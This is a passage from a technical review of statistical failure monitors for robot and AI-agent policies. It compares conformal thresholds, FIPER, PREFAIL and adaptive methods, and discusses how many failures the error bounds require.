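*CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for AI agents that operate computers, tested an alternative to CUSUM whose alarm limit comes from theory. The method treats the p-values as a series of bets against the claim that the run is normal, starting with a stake of 1. If the bets have no advantage in a normal run, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the monitor checks. For α = 10%, the alarm therefore goes off at a stake of 10, and the measured false-alarm rate was 9.7%. The method detected fewer failures than CUSUM, but detected them earlier.

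This bound may not hold on a robot, because successive images are often similar. After one unusual step, the next is likely to look unusual too, so a bet that ignores the previous step may have an advantage even in a normal run.

### FIPER

Römer and colleagues built a monitor called FIPER, which raises an alarm only when two scores are too high at the same step.

The first score measures how unfamiliar the observations are. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second is trained to copy its output on observations from successful runs. The copy is close for familiar observations and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the score is the distance between the two outputs.

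The second score measures the policy's uncertainty. At each step the policy samples between 30 and 256 plans, depending on the task. The monitor divides the space around the gripper into cells and calculates the entropy of the planned positions, which is higher when they are spread over more cells. If half of 32 plans fall in a cell to the left of an obstacle and half in a cell to the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If all 32 fall in different cells, it is 5 bits. Variance could be high in both cases, even though only the second suggests confusion.

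FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window and compares each sum with a separate threshold. Römer and colleagues calibrated it on 50 successful runs of each of three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and 10 of each of two physical tasks (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). They then tested it on 1,500 simulated and 40 physical runs, many with changed objects or starting positions.

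They compared the AND rule, which requires both scores to cross, with an OR rule, which requires only one. They also tried three kinds of threshold. The constant threshold and the conformal band follow the methods of the previous section. The third, which they call time-varying, is set separately for each step so that a share 1 − α of the calibration scores at that step fall below it. They averaged the results over the five tasks and ten values of α from 1% to 10%.

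| Rule | Threshold | Detection rate | True negative rate | Mean detection time (share of time limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Time-varying, per step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| AND | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| AND | Constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| OR | Time-varying, per step | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| OR | Conformal band | 98% | 18% | 8% |
| OR | Constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |

The conference version by Römer and colleagues gives 92% for the first detection rate. The best row depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a needless stop.

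The per-step threshold detects failures earlier because it only has to be higher than most normal scores at that step, while a constant threshold has to be higher than most normal runs' peak scores, wherever in the run they occur. But the per-step threshold limits the false alarm rate at each step separately. With α at 10%, one tenth of successful runs may cross it at step 5 and a different tenth at step 6. Under the AND rule, 35% of successful runs had a false alarm, although α was never above 10%.

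If each score has a bound of α per run, the AND rule has the same bound, because a false alarm requires both scores to cross their thresholds. Yet false-alarm rates were 16% with the band and 13% with the constant threshold, while α averaged 5.5%. Römer and colleagues attribute the excess to the changed conditions, which the bound doesn't cover. They also suspect that using the same runs to train the first score and calibrate the thresholds contributed. The physical tasks also had only 10 calibration runs, too few for the ranking rule to support an α below 9.1%, so nine of the ten α values were too low.

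The headline results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Römer and colleagues chose the window lengths and threshold type that did best in those same tests. FIPER's best windows were 25 and 50 steps long. The longest chair-pushing run took 22 steps and the longest T-pushing run 38, so in these tasks at least one window covered the entire run, and FIPER accumulated from the start, like STAC. The per-step threshold limited the advantage this gave to long runs, because it compared each total with normal totals at the same step.

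### Measuring how early an alarm comes

Detection rates don't measure how quickly a monitor raises an alarm, so testers usually report the mean detection time too. This mean covers only the failures that the monitor detected, so a monitor that catches a few obvious failures and misses the rest can look fast. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every run has a perfect detection time.

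Römer and colleagues combine speed and accuracy in a measure called timestep-wise accuracy. It changes balanced accuracy by giving each detected failure a credit of 1 − t/T, where t is the detection time and T the time limit:

timestep-wise accuracy = ½ × (total credit ÷ number of failed runs + true negative rate)

An alarm raised 30% of the way to the time limit scores 0.7. A monitor gets 0.5 overall if it always raises an alarm at the first step, never raises one, or classifies every run correctly but only at the last step. FIPER's best result was 0.65, compared with 0.60 for FAIL-Detect's score and 0.57 for STAC.

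Larger policies don't seem to make early detection easy. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) scored failures by how much two separately fine-tuned copies of a policy disagreed. This was the most accurate of the five methods they tested, with a balanced accuracy of 0.72 and a timestep-wise accuracy of 0.60. Together with the true negative rate of 81%, these figures imply that the monitor detected about 63% of failures, on average a little under 40% of the way to the time limit.

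Timestep-wise accuracy measures time from the start of the run, so an alarm 30% of the way through scores the same whether the robot drops the block at 20% or at 80%. It also rewards alarms that come before anything has gone wrong.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) uses a different cut-off, counting an alarm as early if it comes before the task's shortest successful run would have ended. Until then every run is still going, so a monitor can't identify failures by their length. On LIBERO's ten long tasks, the study's monitor, which keeps learning after deployment, raised early alarms in 48% of failed runs, compared with 39% for a version that had stopped learning. It also had a lower rate of early false alarms, 7.3% compared with 9.0%. Even an early alarm may come after the failure has become unavoidable.

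### Alarms compared with the moment of failure

Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026), in *RAFAIL*, measured when alarms came relative to the failure. Their monitor tracks relationships between pairs of objects, such as a gripper and a cup, and ignores pairs that don't matter at the current stage of the task. They tested it on 178 physical runs of three tasks: putting a cylinder in a bowl, setting a cup upright and pouring a ball from a cup.

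In each of the 135 failed runs, the step at which the failure occurred was marked by hand and subtracted from the detection time, so a negative result means that the alarm came before the failure. RAFAIL's alarms tended to be closer to the marked failure than those of other monitors, especially in the placing and pouring tasks. Several other monitors mostly raised alarms well before or well after the failure, which suggests that they were reacting to something else.

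These timings leave out missed failures. RAFAIL detected 58.5% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 11.6%, for a balanced accuracy of 73.4%. When Schneider and colleagues tested FIPER on the same runs, it detected 4% or 10% of failures, depending on how they condensed the policy's features, so its timings come from only 6 or 14 runs. These results differ greatly from FIPER's original tests, but the conditions also differed. Schneider and colleagues calibrated on 12 human demonstrations per task instead of runs by the policy, and their policy didn't produce the compact summary of each observation that FIPER normally uses.

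The marked moment is also partly a matter of judgement, because some failures, such as slowly tipping a cup the wrong way, don't have a clear time as dropping it does. Ahmed and colleagues use an automatic rule that also works for stalled robots. It marks the failure when the robot drops the object for the last time, or when a set share of successful runs would have reached a stage that this run never reaches, whichever comes first.

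### The last useful moment

An alarm at the moment of failure may limit the damage, but it can't prevent the failure. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for the last moment when stopping would still help. In their task, a robot arm carries an object on a flat tray at top speed, and the run fails if the object slides off.

They found this moment by replaying each failed run with an emergency stop at different times. If a stop halfway to the failure saved the object, they next tried a later stop; otherwise they tried an earlier one. They halved the interval each time until they found a step at which stopping worked and after which it didn't. The search assumes that any earlier stop would have worked too. They did this in simulation and on a physical robot, where each trial required repeating the motion and resetting the object.

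In PREFAIL, Shangguan and colleagues count an alarm after this moment as a false alarm rather than a detection. This lowers precision, but it also leaves the failed run out of the calculation of recall, their name for the detection rate. Suppose a monitor gives a timely alarm in 60 of 100 failed runs, a late one in 30 and none in 10. Recall is then 60/(60 + 10), or 86%, although only 60% of the failures were still preventable when the alarm came. Counting late alarms as missed failures would give a recall of 60%.

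They also divide the time of each correct alarm by the last useful moment. A ratio of 1 means the robot worked for as long as it safely could. On simulated runs, versions of PREFAIL had ratios of 0.92 to 0.96, with precision of at least 97% and recall of 99.5%. FAIL-Detect raised an alarm in every run, usually less than a quarter of the way to the last useful moment. The comparison favours PREFAIL because it learned from failed runs labelled with the last useful moment, while FAIL-Detect learned only from successful runs.

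A ratio close to 1 is efficient but leaves little time to respond. In one physical run, the object would have fallen after 0.86 seconds, or about 26 camera images. An automatic stop might act in time, but a person almost certainly couldn't. A monitor that calls a person therefore needs a much earlier deadline for raising an alarm than one that stops the motors.

Shangguan and colleagues also tried slowing the robot as the failure score rose, from full speed at a score of 0 to minimum speed at 0.5. The robot completed the run in 1.3 seconds. The planned time at full speed was 1.2 seconds, and moving slowly enough from the start to avoid the failure would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

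## Limiting missed failures

A designer who has limited false alarms to 5% still doesn't know how many failures the monitor will miss. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared monitors for a surgical robot on four tasks, including picking up a needle and pulling back synthetic tissue. They trained a neural network on successful demonstrations to predict what the robot's cameras would show a few steps later, and derived several failure scores from it. One score measures how poorly the actual outcome fits the predictions, and another measures how much the predictions differ from one another.

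Both scores were calibrated on the same 19 successful runs per task with α = 5%, so each threshold was the highest of the 19 runs' peak scores. With the camera on the robot's wrist, the first score raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs and detected 306 of 320 failures. The second raised no false alarms and detected 13 failures.

The peak scores of successful runs can be drawn as one hill on a number line and those of failed runs as another, with the threshold as a vertical line. The false-alarm rate is the share of the successful hill's area that lies to the right of the threshold. The share of the failed hill's area to the left is the miss rate, which equals one minus the detection rate.

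Choosing the false-alarm rate α sets the alarm threshold using only the scores of successful runs. If failed runs score much higher, the monitor catches nearly every failure. If failed and successful runs have the same distribution of scores, it catches only a share α of failures, no more than random alarms would. It can do even worse if failed runs score lower than successful ones. For example, a stuck robot may make very consistent plans and get a low score from a monitor designed to detect erratic ones.

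### Ranking the failed runs

To limit missed failures, the designer can apply the ranking rule in mirror image, using failed runs:

1. Collect N failed runs that played no part in building the score, and note the highest score in each.
2. Sort these N peaks from lowest to highest.
3. Choose ε, the miss rate to accept.
4. Compute j = ⌊(N + 1)ε⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.
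5. Use the j-th lowest peak as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever the score reaches it.

Suppose the designer has 19 failed towel folds and accepts a miss rate of 10%. Then j = 20 × 0.1 = 2. If the two lowest peaks are 0.35 and 0.48, the threshold is 0.48. The monitor misses a new failure only if its peak is below 0.48, which puts it in one of the two lowest of 20 equally likely places. In general:

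chance of a miss = j / (N + 1) ≤ ε

As with false alarms, ties can only lower this chance, and the bound holds for any score. A bad score gives a low threshold, which causes more false alarms.

The peak in step 1 should be the highest score up to the last moment when an alarm would still help. Otherwise the rule counts late alarms as detections. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) build this time limit into the labels. A person watches recorded flights of a drone and stops each one when it first looks unsafe. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the drone's state comes close enough to one at which the person stopped a flight. The cut-off distance comes from ranking the distances between these recorded states.

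Their proof lets them use each failure both to build the score and to calibrate it, which helps when failures are scarce. They tried the method on a simulated drone that steered by camera through a gate. One person watched 200 flights and stopped 45 of them. The researchers drew 30 of those failures at random to set up the monitor, tested it on the remaining flights, and repeated this 20 times. The average miss rate stayed below ε however they compressed the images, but the false-alarm rate depended on the compression.

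Feldman and colleagues also point out that the share of all runs that fail without an alarm is at most ε × b. With a base rate b of 2% and ε = 5%, that is at most 1 run in 1,000.

### How many failures the bound takes

The rule works only if j is at least 1, because there is no peak below the lowest one. So (N + 1)ε must be at least 1, which gives:

N ≥ 1/ε − 1

A 5% limit therefore requires at least 19 failures. If 2% of runs fail, collecting them takes about 950 runs. The towel-folding policy failed in 2 of 50 runs, which is too few failures to support a limit below 1/3.

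Like the false-alarm bound, this bound is an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 failures and the lowest peak as the threshold, the true miss rate exceeds 5% for 38% of such sets and exceeds 10% for 14% of them. A designer who wants to be 95% sure that the true miss rate is at most 5% can still use the lowest peak, but needs at least 59 recorded failures. The true miss rate exceeds 5% only if all N recorded failures come from the highest-scoring 95% of possible failures, which has probability 0.95ᴺ. This probability first falls below 5% at N = 59.

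| Miss rate to accept, ε | Failures needed on average | Runs if b = 2% | Failures needed for 95% confidence | Runs if b = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 450 | 29 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 19 | 950 | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 99 | 4,950 | 299 | 14,950 |

Requiring 95% confidence in the bound also causes more false alarms because it lowers the alarm threshold. With 59 failures, the average bound would allow the third lowest peak as the threshold, while the 95% version has to use the lowest.

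### Driving and grasping

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach on recorded driving and simulated grasping. In the driving tests, software predicted the paths of nearby road users, and the monitor warned the driver if one was likely to come too close. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 50 to 70 unsafe examples from the nuScenes collection of recordings and about 50 from the company Lyft's collection. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the miss rate stayed within the proven limit. The false-alarm rate on nuScenes was generally well below 1%. Many ordinary scenes probably have no other road user close to the car, which would make them easy to tell from dangerous ones.

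Grasping was harder. A neural network estimated the chance that a planned grasp would succeed, and the monitor warned if that chance was too low. Lowering ε from 10% to 5% cut the share of failures it missed from 10% to 5%, but raised the share of good grasps that set off false alarms from 4% to 11%. The monitor checked each grasp only once, before the robot moved, so false alarms couldn't add up over a run.

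The researchers then replaced the score with random numbers. The miss rate still met its limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

Having too few failures has a similar effect. Luo and colleagues prove that a monitor that relies only on the ranking has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (N + 1)ε, where N is the number of failures and ε is the limit on the miss rate. With 9 failures, setting the threshold at the lowest peak gives a miss rate of 10%. To reach 5%, the monitor would have to raise an alarm in half of all runs regardless of the score. They suggest collecting about 1.5 times the minimum number of failures, or about 30 for a 5% limit.

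They say a high-confidence guarantee requires many more failures, a number that grows with 1/ε². Their general-purpose inequality gives about 600 failures for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. The 59 in the table are enough because the threshold is the lowest peak. The monitor would therefore have missed none of the recorded failures, which makes an exact calculation possible.

The bound applies to each future failure separately, but misses may still occur in clusters. This matters little to one driver, who may never have a second near-collision, but a company with a large fleet could have many misses at once. In the Lyft tests, the miss rate varied little from one random split to another.

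### Bounds on both error rates

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, took a different route, which limits missed failures and false alarms together. They used PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to a whole range of neural networks with slightly different weights instead of a single one. The designer starts with one probability distribution over the weights and adjusts it in training. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data:

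true error ≤ training error + √[(D + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

Here N is the number of training runs and D measures how far training moved the distribution from its starting point. The second term penalizes fitting the data too closely and shrinks as N grows. Because the bound holds with high probability over the training data, the designer can rely on the one data set collected.

The "error" in this formula is the share of all runs that the monitor gets wrong, so it has the same weakness as plain accuracy when failures are rare. In a small example from Farid and colleagues, the robot sees only part of what determines success, and the monitor with the lowest possible error never raises an alarm if 12.5% of runs or fewer fail. They therefore derived another version that weights the two kinds of error separately and bounds each. Its penalty depends on the number of examples of the rarer outcome, so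 extra successful runs don't make up for a shortage of failures.

Tests of the method used a drone avoiding obstacles and a robot arm grasping mugs. The drone test used 10,000 simulated environments to choose the starting distribution and another 10,000 to compute the bound. The drone crashed in 25.3% of the standard environments. The bound on the monitor's overall error was 12.8%, and the measured error was 10.1%. The separate bounds on missed failures and false alarms were also close to the measured rates. On the physical arm, one of three monitors made 4 errors in 30 attempts, or 13.3%, slightly above its bound of 13.0%. Thirty attempts are too few to count against the theory, and the real camera images also differed from the simulated ones.

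These policies failed often, so failures were easy to collect. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them would be much harder for a policy with a 99.9% success rate. Such a policy would fail about 10 times in 10,000 runs.

### What a small test can show

A test with no missed failures doesn't prove a miss rate of zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all of n independent failures is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

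| Failures tested, none missed | Miss rate could be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a monitor misses none of n failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is roughly 3/n. In the physical drone tests by Farid and colleagues, the two monitors missed none of 11 failures. Even if we treat them as one monitor, the exact bound is still about 24%.

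When a monitor misses some failures, an exact binomial interval gives the range of plausible detection rates. Ahmed and colleagues tested their sparse-feature monitor on a physical robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. Its measured detection rate is 73%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 94%. There is only a 2.5% chance that the monitor would catch 8 or more of 11 failures if its true rate were 39%, or 8 or fewer if it were 94%. The measured false-alarm rate is 12.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 53%.

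The AUC was 0.84, with a reported interval of 0.64 to 1.00. This result is probably somewhat optimistic because the monitor was the best of several the researchers had specified in advance.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether detection was weaker on the robot than in simulation because there were few robot runs. They drew random sets of simulated runs with the same numbers of failures and successes as on the robot, then trained and tested monitors on them in the same way. The median AUC was between 0.86 and 1.00, depending on the tasks, while the robot's main monitors had reached only 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on a cup-stacking task. The researchers instead attribute the weaker detection to the robot recordings. An operator stopped each failing run about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9–14% of its images showed the failure, compared with 64–66% in simulation.

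This comparison suggests that a monitor can learn from about 20 runs, but a test on 11 failures still gives an imprecise estimate of the detection rate. Narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points either side would take roughly 75 failures.

### Failures unlike the recorded ones

All of these calculations assume that future failures will resemble the recorded ones. Feldman and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using a simulated drone that flew between pillars. They recorded 25 collisions and set ε to 5%. When every recorded flight had started in the lower half of the room, the monitor had no examples of collisions with the upper pillars, and its miss rate rose far above 5% as more test flights started in the upper half. When a quarter of the recorded flights had started in the upper half, the miss rate stayed near 5% whatever the mix of test flights. The proportions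 of each kind of collision in the recordings mattered much less than whether each kind was recorded at all.

A monitor can also meet a limit on the overall miss rate while never catching one type of failure. If 5% of failures are of one type, the monitor could miss them all and still meet a 5% limit. In the cup-stacking task, where the robot puts two cups inside a third, the monitor of Ahmed and colleagues caught 8 of 14 failures, including all six on the second cup but none of the four on the first.

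The designer can set a separate limit for each type of failure, apply the ranking rule to each type, and use the lowest resulting threshold. If the rule gives a threshold of 0.55 for dropped towels and 0.48 for bad folds, a threshold of 0.48 meets both limits. Feldman and colleagues propose a similar method for cases where people disagree about what is unsafe. Each person has a separate warning region, and the alarm sounds if the robot enters any of them.

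Setting a separate limit for each failure type takes much more data, because a 5% limit needs 19 failures of every type. If one type makes up a tenth of all failures, the designer has to record about 190 failures to get 19 of that type. If 2% of runs fail, that takes about 9,500 runs.

Staging failures is quicker. The rule uses failed runs only, so the calibration set doesn't have to contain failures and successes in their natural proportions. But Römer and colleagues note that causing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings. Staged failures may also be easier to detect. In the surgical tests, 90 failures happened naturally and the researchers caused another 230, for example by forcing the gripper open or freezing the camera image. The best monitor detected 98.7% of the staged failures and 87.8% of the natural ones. A threshold calibrated on staged failures alone could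 therefore be too high for natural ones.

None of this gives a bound for a type of failure that nobody has recorded. A monitor that flags anything unfamiliar may still catch it, but the designer can't say how often. Moving the robot to a new workplace can bring both new failures and new kinds of success, which affects both bounds.

### When no threshold meets both limits

A designer with recordings of both successful and failed runs can check whether one threshold satisfies both limits. In the earlier towel example, the threshold must be at least 0.61 to limit false alarms to 10%, based on the 19 successful folds. It must be at most 0.48 to limit misses to 10%, based on the 19 failed folds, so no threshold meets both limits. If the second lowest peak among the failures had been 0.70, any threshold between 0.61 and 0.70 would have met both.

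Part of the gap may come from small samples, since both rules are conservative when they have few runs. More runs can close that part. The rest comes from the overlap between the two score distributions and would remain even with unlimited data. The designer could accept a looser limit, depending on how harmful a missed failure and a needless stop would be. If neither limit can be loosened, the designer has to change the monitor.

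A better score separates failures from successes more clearly. In the surgical tests, the same kind of score detected 46% of failures from a fixed camera and 96% from the camera on the wrist, which had a closer view of the instrument's tip.

A second check can help if it catches failures that the first one misses. Huang and colleagues added a score for unfamiliar images, adapted from FAIL-Detect, and raised an alarm if either score crossed its threshold. With the fixed camera, detection rose from 46% to 64%, with still no false alarms in 80 successful runs. With the wrist camera, detection rose from 95.6% to 97.2%, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from 2.5% to 3.8%. They also say that some faults, such as a frozen camera, may need only a simple dedicated check.

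The second check can also be slower and run only in doubtful cases. In the towel example, the robot could continue while the score is below 0.48, stop when it rises above 0.61, and ask a person to check any score in between. The person will sometimes let a failing run continue or stop a good one, so the designer has to allow for those errors when setting both limits.

If the score is weak and no second check is good enough, a strict limit on missed failures pushes the threshold so low that the alarm goes off in most runs. A person then has to supervise nearly every attempt, so the robot no longer works autonomously.

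## When deployment differs from the calibration data

A threshold set for 10% false alarms keeps that rate only while new successful runs have the same distribution of scores as the calibration runs. Many ordinary changes alter it. A new object on the table makes the robot's observations less familiar. A reworded instruction changes a VLA's internal features even if the scene stays the same. Worn gripper pads let objects slip, so the robot has to grasp again and a running total has longer to grow. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho et al., 2026) also lists sensor drift and changes in how operators behave, and warns that the calibrated thresholds may then no longer give the expected error rates.

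One monitor predicts what the robot's cameras will show next and uses its own uncertainty as the failure score. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the score generally rose when the block had a new colour or less friction. Such a rise is useful if the change makes the policy fail, but causes false alarms if the policy still succeeds.

Scores can also fall. Suppose a policy update makes the robot's plans more consistent, so peak scores drop from about 0.5 to 0.3 in successful runs and from about 0.8 to 0.5 in failed ones. With the old threshold of 0.61, the monitor never raises an alarm. The operator sees no false alarms and may think the monitor has improved.

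A change that affects only some runs can still raise the overall false-alarm rate. Suppose one in five successful runs involves a new kind of towel, and 80% of those runs raise an alarm. If the false-alarm rate for the other successful runs stays at 10%, the overall rate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%.

### Crumpled towels and green towels

Xu and colleagues tested their two-armed robot under changed conditions in two tasks. In the first, the robot folds a flat red towel twice and pushes it to the corner of the table. They crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. In the second, one arm sets a fallen cup upright while the other wipes up the spill with a towel and puts the towel back. They used a green towel for this task, when the training data had only white and grey ones.

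| Task | Changed condition | Successes in 50 test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Towel folding | Crumpled towel, blue spatula | 29 |
| Spill cleaning, diffusion policy | Green towel | 26 |
| Spill cleaning, flow-matching policy | Green towel | 38 |

The changes also made the policies worse. Success at towel folding fell from 96% to 58%, and the diffusion policy's success at spill cleaning fell from 82% to 52%.

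Xu and colleagues first calibrated the time-varying threshold only on successful runs in familiar conditions. With this calibration, most of the scores they compared became less accurate, and the true negative rate was sometimes close to zero. In the towel test, a rate of zero would mean a false alarm in all 29 successful runs.

Calibrating a separate threshold on successful runs from each condition worked better. The comparison is rough because these thresholds were tested on only 20 runs per condition, with the other 30 presumably needed for calibration. The 20 towel runs included 12 successes, so a single false alarm changes the true negative rate by about 8 percentage points.

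In simulation, the threshold from familiar conditions also worked well after the researchers raised a camera by 10 cm partway through each run. They suggest that the policies on the physical robot were more sensitive to the changes they made there.

They attribute the excess alarms to the slow, jittery successes that they thought should perhaps count as failures. Whether the alarms were false depends on what the robot's owner needs. Stopping the robot was needless if only the folded towel matters, but some of these runs were failures if each fold has to take less than a minute or if jerky movements could knock over a glass. Testers should set such limits on time and movement before the test.

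Poor movement may not fully explain the false alarms. FAIL-Detect's leading score measures how unfamiliar the observations are, and the spatula is in view from the start, so its appearance alone could raise the score. The detection times of the false alarms could help separate the two causes, because an alarm at the first step can't be a response to jerky movement. However, Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. This fits their explanation of poor movement better than it fits the spatula's appearance.

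### Calibrating on old tasks and testing on new ones

A VLA can receive an instruction that nobody has tried before, so designers can't collect calibration runs for every task. *SAFE* therefore calibrates on successful runs of seen tasks and tests on unseen ones. *FailureSpot* (2026) also builds its threshold from seen tasks. SAFE's true negative rate was close to the intended 1 − α in two of five test settings and lower in the other three. None of the monitors it was compared with met the target consistently either.

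*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calibration method with a different score. SAFE's training treats every step of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot did well until the last moment. Hide-and-Seek instead trains its model to give failed runs a higher peak score than successful ones. It also finds the sharpest rise in score within each failed run and trains the model to score steps after that point higher than steps before it.

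On a physical arm controlled by π0.5, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy in cube tasks fell from 96.6% on seen tasks to 91.4% on new ones. The balanced accuracy of the SAFE version that adds up its outputs fell from 99.2% to 79.7%. In kitchen tasks, both monitors did better on new tasks than on seen ones.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability holds only approximately for new tasks. They argue that the threshold still transfers well because successful runs have similar scores on seen and new tasks. Balanced accuracy alone can't confirm this, but they also report plain accuracy, and the two together give a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate.

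On new LIBERO tasks with π0, Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 89.2% and a plain accuracy of 92.1%. The version of SAFE that keeps a memory of earlier steps had 60.9% and 52.8%. If about 84% of these runs succeeded, as in the benchmark as a whole, the false-alarm rates were about 7% for Hide-and-Seek and 50% for SAFE, compared with an average target (α) of 20%. It therefore seems that Hide-and-Seek stayed well within its target on the new tasks while SAFE far exceeded it.

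### SAFECAST

A designer who can guess what will change can record examples in advance. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (*SAFECAST*, 2026) tried this with SAFE. In simulation, they added irrelevant objects to LIBERO scenes and used ChatGPT to reword the instructions without changing the task. On a physical arm, they also used clutter, different backgrounds and new objects. They ran the policies again under these conditions and added the new runs to SAFE's training data, its calibration set, or both.

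The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate and is high only when both are high. Each figure is an average over nine values of α from 10% to 90%.

| Changed runs added to | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, physical | π0-FAST, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (SAFE) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Training | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
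| Both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Most of the gain came from training, but with π0 on the physical arm, even the best result was below that of a monitor that always raises an alarm.

Few operators would choose an α near 90%, so the results at α = 10% are more relevant to practice. At that level, SAFE's F1 score with π0 on the physical arm was only 0.17, which implies that it detected roughly a tenth of the failures. Adding changed runs to training raised the F1 score to 0.45. Adding them to calibration as well lowered it to 0.30, probably because successful runs in changed conditions have higher failure scores and so raise the threshold. With π0-FAST, the F1 score also fell, from 0.77 with changed runs in training only to 0.69 with them in both.

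Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a "ROC-AUC", which rose from 0.33 to 0.45 for π0 in simulation when they added changed runs to both. These figures can't be compared with an ordinary AUC because they cover only the part of the ROC curve between the thresholds for α = 10% and α = 90%. A monitor that caught every failure while its false-alarm rate went from 5% to 45% over that range would score only 0.40, so a value below 0.5 doesn't mean a monitor is worse than guessing. The figure can also rise just because the thresholds move. Adding changed runs only to calibration, which doesn't change the failure scores, raised it from 0.33 to 0.44.

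More variety did not always help. For OpenVLA in simulation, adding reworded instructions to visual changes raised the F1 score from 0.922 to 0.959, but adding further changes, such as different lighting and table textures, generally made the monitor worse. Rajaprakash and colleagues also say their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may not help with changes unlike the recorded ones.

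### Separate thresholds and weighted runs

Separate thresholds for each setting, as in the towel test, can restore the bound if the calibration runs match the setting. But each setting needs its own successful runs, at least 19 for α = 5%, and the robot needs a way to identify which setting it is in. Ten settings would take at least 190 successful runs, or about 380 attempts if the policy succeeds half the time.

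If only the mix of conditions has changed, the designer can reuse the old runs with different weights. Suppose the calibration set contains 30 successful folds in daylight and 10 under a lamp, but half of the robot's successful folds will now be under the lamp. Each lamp run should then count three times as much as a daylight run, which gives the 40 runs a total weight of 60.

The new run also needs a weight, for the same reason that the ranking rule uses M + 1. If it takes place under the lamp, its weight is 3 and the total is 63. The threshold is the lowest peak for which the calibration runs at or below it have a combined weight of at least 56.7, which is 90% of the total. Suppose the four highest peaks are 0.82, 0.77, 0.70 and 0.62, and the top three come from lamp runs. The runs with peaks up to 0.77 have a combined weight of 57, and those with peaks up to 0.70 have only 54, so the threshold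 is 0.77. Without weights, the ranking rule would have chosen 0.62.

This method, called weighted conformal prediction, requires the designer to know or estimate how common each condition will be. The distribution of scores within each condition must also stay the same, and every condition the robot meets in deployment must appear in the calibration set. Reweighting recordings of red towels cannot make them represent a green one. Unequal weights also make the threshold less certain. In this example, the 40 runs determine it about as precisely as 30 equally weighted runs would.

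### Adaptive thresholds

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold as the robot works, so the designer doesn't have to predict what will change. After each successful run, it updates the significance level:

α_next = α_now + γ(α − error)

Here α is the target, the error is 1 if the run had a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A false alarm lowers α_now, which raises the threshold, while a run without one lowers the threshold slightly. The trace below uses a target of 10%, γ = 0.05 and 99 calibration runs.

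| Successful run | α_now | Peak used as threshold | False alarm? | α_next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90th lowest | No | 10.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 90th lowest | Yes | 6% |
| 3 | 6% | 94th lowest | Yes | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 99th lowest | No | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 98th lowest | No | 2.5% |

One false alarm moves α_now as far as nine runs without an alarm move it back, so α_now settles only when about one successful run in ten has a false alarm.

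*Streaming Failure Forecasting* applies the same idea directly to the threshold τ, for scores between 0 and 1:

τ_next = τ_now + η(error − α)

After N successful runs, the threshold has moved by η × (number of false alarms − αN). It can't have moved by more than 1 + η, because it never goes more than one step beyond the range of the scores. Dividing by ηN gives:

|false-alarm rate − α| ≤ (1 + η) / (ηN)

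This holds for any sequence of runs, exchangeable or not. With η = 0.05, as in the study, the right-hand side is 21/N. After 1,000 successful runs, the false-alarm rate must be within about 2 percentage points of the target. After 100, it could still be 21 points away, so the bound is of little use on the first day in a new workplace. A larger η tightens the bound but makes the threshold move further after each false alarm. The bound covers only the average over all runs so far, so it can hold even if false alarms were frequent one week, provided they were rare during the rest of the month.

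In simulation, the study tested dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera and worn gripper fingers. The false-alarm rate stayed near its 10% target except when the light and object colours changed together.

The threshold must change only after successful runs. If it also changed after failed runs and counted every alarm as an error, it would settle at a level where 10% of all runs raise an alarm. If half the runs failed, the monitor could then detect at most 20% of failures.

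### Runs that the alarm cuts short

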